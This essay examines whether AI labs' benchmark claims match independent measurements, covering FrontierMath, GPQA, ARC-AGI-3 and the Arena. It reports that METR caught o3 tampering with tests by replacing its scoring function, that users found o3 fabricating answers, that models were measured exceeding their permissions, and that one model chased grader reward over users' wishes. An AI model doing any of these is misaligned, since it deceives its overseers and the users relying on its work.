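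The essay attributes this mainly to the format. FrontierMath requires only a final answer, while olympiads and working mathematicians require proofs. The author had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make the problems creative. In such contests, the main idea is often obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is the calculation. OpenAI's similar scores on the hardest tier and on the whole benchmark fit this account. Perhaps each tier contained a similar share of problems that turned out to need no new idea.

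The essay itself raises the obvious objection that the author used the ordinary chat interface and gave the model a few tries at most, while OpenAI's high score came from far longer reasoning. After Glazer described the traces, the author called it an interesting update that the model could catch its mistakes when it had more time, but still had no idea what a score of 32% implied about mathematical ability. The comparison with school contests is therefore best taken as evidence about the product, not about how o3-mini would have done on proofs with OpenAI's internal setup.

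The essay also argues that keeping a benchmark's problems secret stops readers from judging what a score means. Few people seem to have studied even the public examples closely. The author noticed a nonsensical formula in one of them four months after Epoch AI published it. The mathematician who wrote the problem admitted the mistake, but thought that calling the whole problem nonsense went too far. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so every score from 2024 and 2025 comes from a partly faulty test. The errors would have affected both OpenAI's and Epoch AI's runs, so they probably don't explain the gap.

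Glazer was open to a different design for future projects, in which Epoch AI would collect perhaps 30 new problems in a month, test all the models on them immediately, and then publish them. No company could have trained on the problems before the test, and anyone could examine the ones the models had solved.

### What Mowshowitz made of the release

Mowshowitz had taken the December scores largely at face value, but by April he was giving more weight to what the model was like to use. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, he refused to reproduce some of OpenAI's graphs because their vertical axes were misleading, and complained that others compared o3 only with OpenAI's reasoning models and left out o1-pro. Most of the other results in his benchmark section came from outsiders. o3 led several leaderboards run by Scale AI and did extremely well on a test of long stories, but it was weaker on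 WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark.

He also quoted a post about Epoch AI's new FrontierMath results. The benchmark section does not compare them with the 25% from December. He was struck that o4-mini had nearly doubled o3's score and had also beaten it on WeirdML. He called this "a big hint" but did not explain what he meant.

He thought the main improvement was that o3 could decide when to search the web or run code and then combine the results. That mattered more to him than whether the model was smarter in the abstract, and he expected to use o3 for most of his queries. An OpenAI employee he quoted went further and told people to "ignore literally all the benchmarks".

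His post also shows how an outside test can rate a model too low or too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents on long tasks, had three weeks with o3 and made no special effort to draw out its best performance. Three engineer-weeks of such work on o1 had more than doubled its result on an early version of METR's main measure. METR listed the lack of such work as a minor limitation of its o3 results, but Mowshowitz thought it was a major one, since o3's true capability could be much higher. METR also caught o3 tampering with the tests, for example by replacing the function that scored its work. In one set of 164 attempts, METR found seven cases of cheating and counted them as failures. If it had missed them, o3's total would have been far above expert level.

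Users soon noticed that o3 often made things up, a fault the capability benchmarks had not revealed. One user said it was "insanely brilliant" about 75% of the time and lying the other 25%, and went back to Google's Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's own tests had found that o3 hallucinated at a much higher rate than o1, and the company published that result with the release.

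## How lab scores and outside tests have compared since

The gap for o3 was unusually large. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond score with the published one. The two scores were close for all eight models.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
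| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

The gaps between the labs' reported GPQA scores and Epoch AI's measurements average about 0.7 points, and none is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without that score, the average gap is 1.1 points, and six of the seven labs reported slightly higher scores than Epoch AI measured. That difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

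The comparison would miss a moderate exaggeration, though. Epoch AI's standard errors run from 2 to about 3 points, and a gap has to be roughly twice that to count as significant, so even a 5-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick would not have counted. The standard errors also seem to include chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains. The labs and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that variation can't explain a gap between their scores, and the test is probably too lenient.

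It also covers only one benchmark and one model per lab. GPQA is easy to reproduce because its questions are multiple choice, so tools and scaffolds matter little. The questions are also public, so models may have trained on them, and a rerun can't detect that.

FrontierMath is much harder to reproduce, but the gap there had also nearly closed by the time of GPT-5. OpenAI reported a score of 26.3% in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives a corrected score of 27% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

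### Scores that nobody else reports

Most of the benchmarks in release announcements get much less scrutiny than GPQA. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. GPQA Diamond was one of the few in wide use, so Epoch AI's comparison tested the labs where rivals and outsiders were most likely to notice a wrong number.

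The study leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which a company may report more results. Some benchmarks may also have been too new to spread. But the habit continued into 2026. Mowshowitz lists nine benchmarks in OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. GPQA Diamond is not among them, and one of the nine is internal to OpenAI, so an independent score for it may never appear.

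### Two correct scores for one model

ARC Prize had its scores for GPT-6 Astra ready on launch day in September 2026, so nobody had to wait for them, but people still used them to make the wrong comparison.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on the benchmark, whose games come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter," which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

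Memory seems to account for most of the difference. In the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the same change barely affected the score because it was already above 98%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning was switched off.

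A widely shared comparison gave the newer model 99.9% and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard setup. In that setup the newer model scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. Constantin admits that her outlet, The Next Web, also published the mismatched comparison. She also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, which is a reason to wait a few days before relying even on a lab's own numbers.

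By November, the choice of setup could change which company appeared to be ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard setup, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%.

### When the outside score is the faulty one

The Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers, so developers don't score their own models. In 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena still gave a few large companies an advantage by letting them test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. The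 Arena's operators disputed that it was unfair and said they tried to honour every developer's requests for tests.

Meta's self-reported GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch AI's. A buyer would have learned more from Meta's score than from the Arena ranking of a specially tuned version.

FrontierMath had a different fault. Many of its problems contained errors. At launch Epoch AI estimated that 7% did, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the share at 42% and introduced a corrected version. Epoch AI's changelog supports that figure, listing 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of the original 350.

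The models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version, but all their scores went up. So the independent tester had understated every model's abilities for a year and a half.

The errors may also have misled Epoch AI about the limits of AI. In October 2025 it pooled all its FrontierMath runs and found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated that the same models would together solve less than 70% however many attempts they got. The audit later found errors in about 43% of the problems in the three tiers that this estimate covered, which leaves 57% sound. Many of the problems that looked out of reach probably had a wrong answer in the key or a faulty statement, though the match between the two 57% figures may be partly a coincidence, since the solved problems need not be the same as the sound ones.

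According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June 2026 without that access, scoring 87% on the three main tiers and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns a newer collection, Open Problems. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so there are no solutions to leak. A program called a verifier checks each proposed answer. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, although OpenAI was the only buyer when the collection launched in July 2026. A company with a verifier can privately test as many attempts as it likes. But if an attempt succeeds, the company has usually solved a real mathematical problem, so this advantage distorts the result much less.

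### Scores that a lab may want to be low

Mowshowitz's rule that a benchmark score is an upper bound depends on the lab wanting a high score. On tests of dangerous abilities, the lab may prefer a low one, because a high enough score may require extra safeguards or a delay under its safety policy. Nobody then has a commercial reason to look for a bug that might have lowered the score.

In November 2026 METR found that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated how much progress at the company had accelerated, so anyone who had treated the report's account as an upper bound on that acceleration would have been wrong. The account was not a benchmark score, and the understatement alone doesn't show whether the mistake was honest or self-serving.

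The same caution applies when the score measures bad behaviour. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A suspicious reader would treat that 0% as a lower bound on how often GPT-6 Astra exceeds its permissions.

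Outside tests of behaviour aren't necessarily better. On GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. But Mowshowitz thought the model seemed "pretty misaligned", because it tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. He concluded that the accuracy of alignment metrics "leaves much to be desired".

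### What waiting costs

By October 2025, the best score Epoch AI had seen on a single run of FrontierMath was 29%, above the 25.2% OpenAI had announced for o3 ten months earlier. GPT-5 got this score at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of a million tokens per problem. With the usual limit of 100,000 tokens, it scored 25%.

Ignoring the December figure did little harm to people choosing a product, because no model on sale could match it until the summer, but it was much worse for anyone trying to predict what AI would soon be able to do. In October, Epoch AI projected that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Fable 5 got 87% in June, although the corrected problems account for some of the rise. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, missing about one problem. Someone who dismissed the 25% as hype and looked again only when an outsider reproduced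 it would have had about eight months before the benchmark was nearly exhausted.

People who wait may also lose the chance to test a model at all. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because the US government objected to a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. By then many users had decided that they valued the model, but anyone who had planned to try it the following week could not.

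### How long Mowshowitz waits now

Mowshowitz himself usually waits only a short time. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 around the end of June 2026, he wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that "as usual it will take a few days" to assess it. He accepted Anthropic's description of the model as a cheaper and faster version of Opus 4.8, and so called it a relatively minor development. This exception is sensible because a company gains little by underselling its product.

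In November, Mowshowitz departed further from his rule by treating Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index score as proof of a new ability. But he didn't choose his tools by their scores. He noted that some official benchmarks showed minimal gains over the cheaper Opus 5.5, and that Opus still led on two where a judge grades the finished work. He kept Opus as his default, found it better for editing, and used Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

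The reverse happened with GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Outside benchmarks largely supported OpenAI's claims, but most of the user reports that Mowshowitz collected were negative. Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, and it tied with Fable on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis unless Fable ran at its maximum setting. It scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. Mowshowitz concluded that the model had very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it could solve extremely hard problems and still struggle to work out what the user had asked for. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had more work to do on making the new models nice to work with.

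Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. So for these models, independent benchmark scores confirmed the labs' figures but didn't establish whether the models were good at the job.

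### Could outsiders run every release test?

ARC Prize's launch-day report on GPT-6 Astra is close to what *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes for every release, and it shows how expensive the proposal would be. ARC Prize tested Astra on one benchmark, in both setups and at several levels of reasoning effort. The eight runs at the four highest levels cost about $226,000 in total.

Outsiders also have many releases to test. Baack and colleagues found 112 in 2025 that highlighted at least one benchmark, more than two a week from just 11 developers. To keep up, outsiders would need a much shorter list of tests, and the companies would have to stop choosing tests that make their models look good.

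Testing on launch day also requires early access, which the company controls. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an advance look at GPT-6 Astra and sceptics did not. An auditor that depends on the next invitation has a reason to be lenient. Financial support creates the same problem, even when it is indirect. OpenAI supplied the API credits for Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 in October 2025. Epoch AI disclosed this, and nothing suggests that it affected the results, but an auditor that needed such help for every release would find it harder to stay independent.

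A rule that only outside evaluators may publish scores would also remove a useful check on their work. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in those experiments, but a bug in its software set the effort to medium. The mistake changed the FrontierMath score by only about two points. If such an error were larger, a conflicting score from the developer might be the first sign of it.
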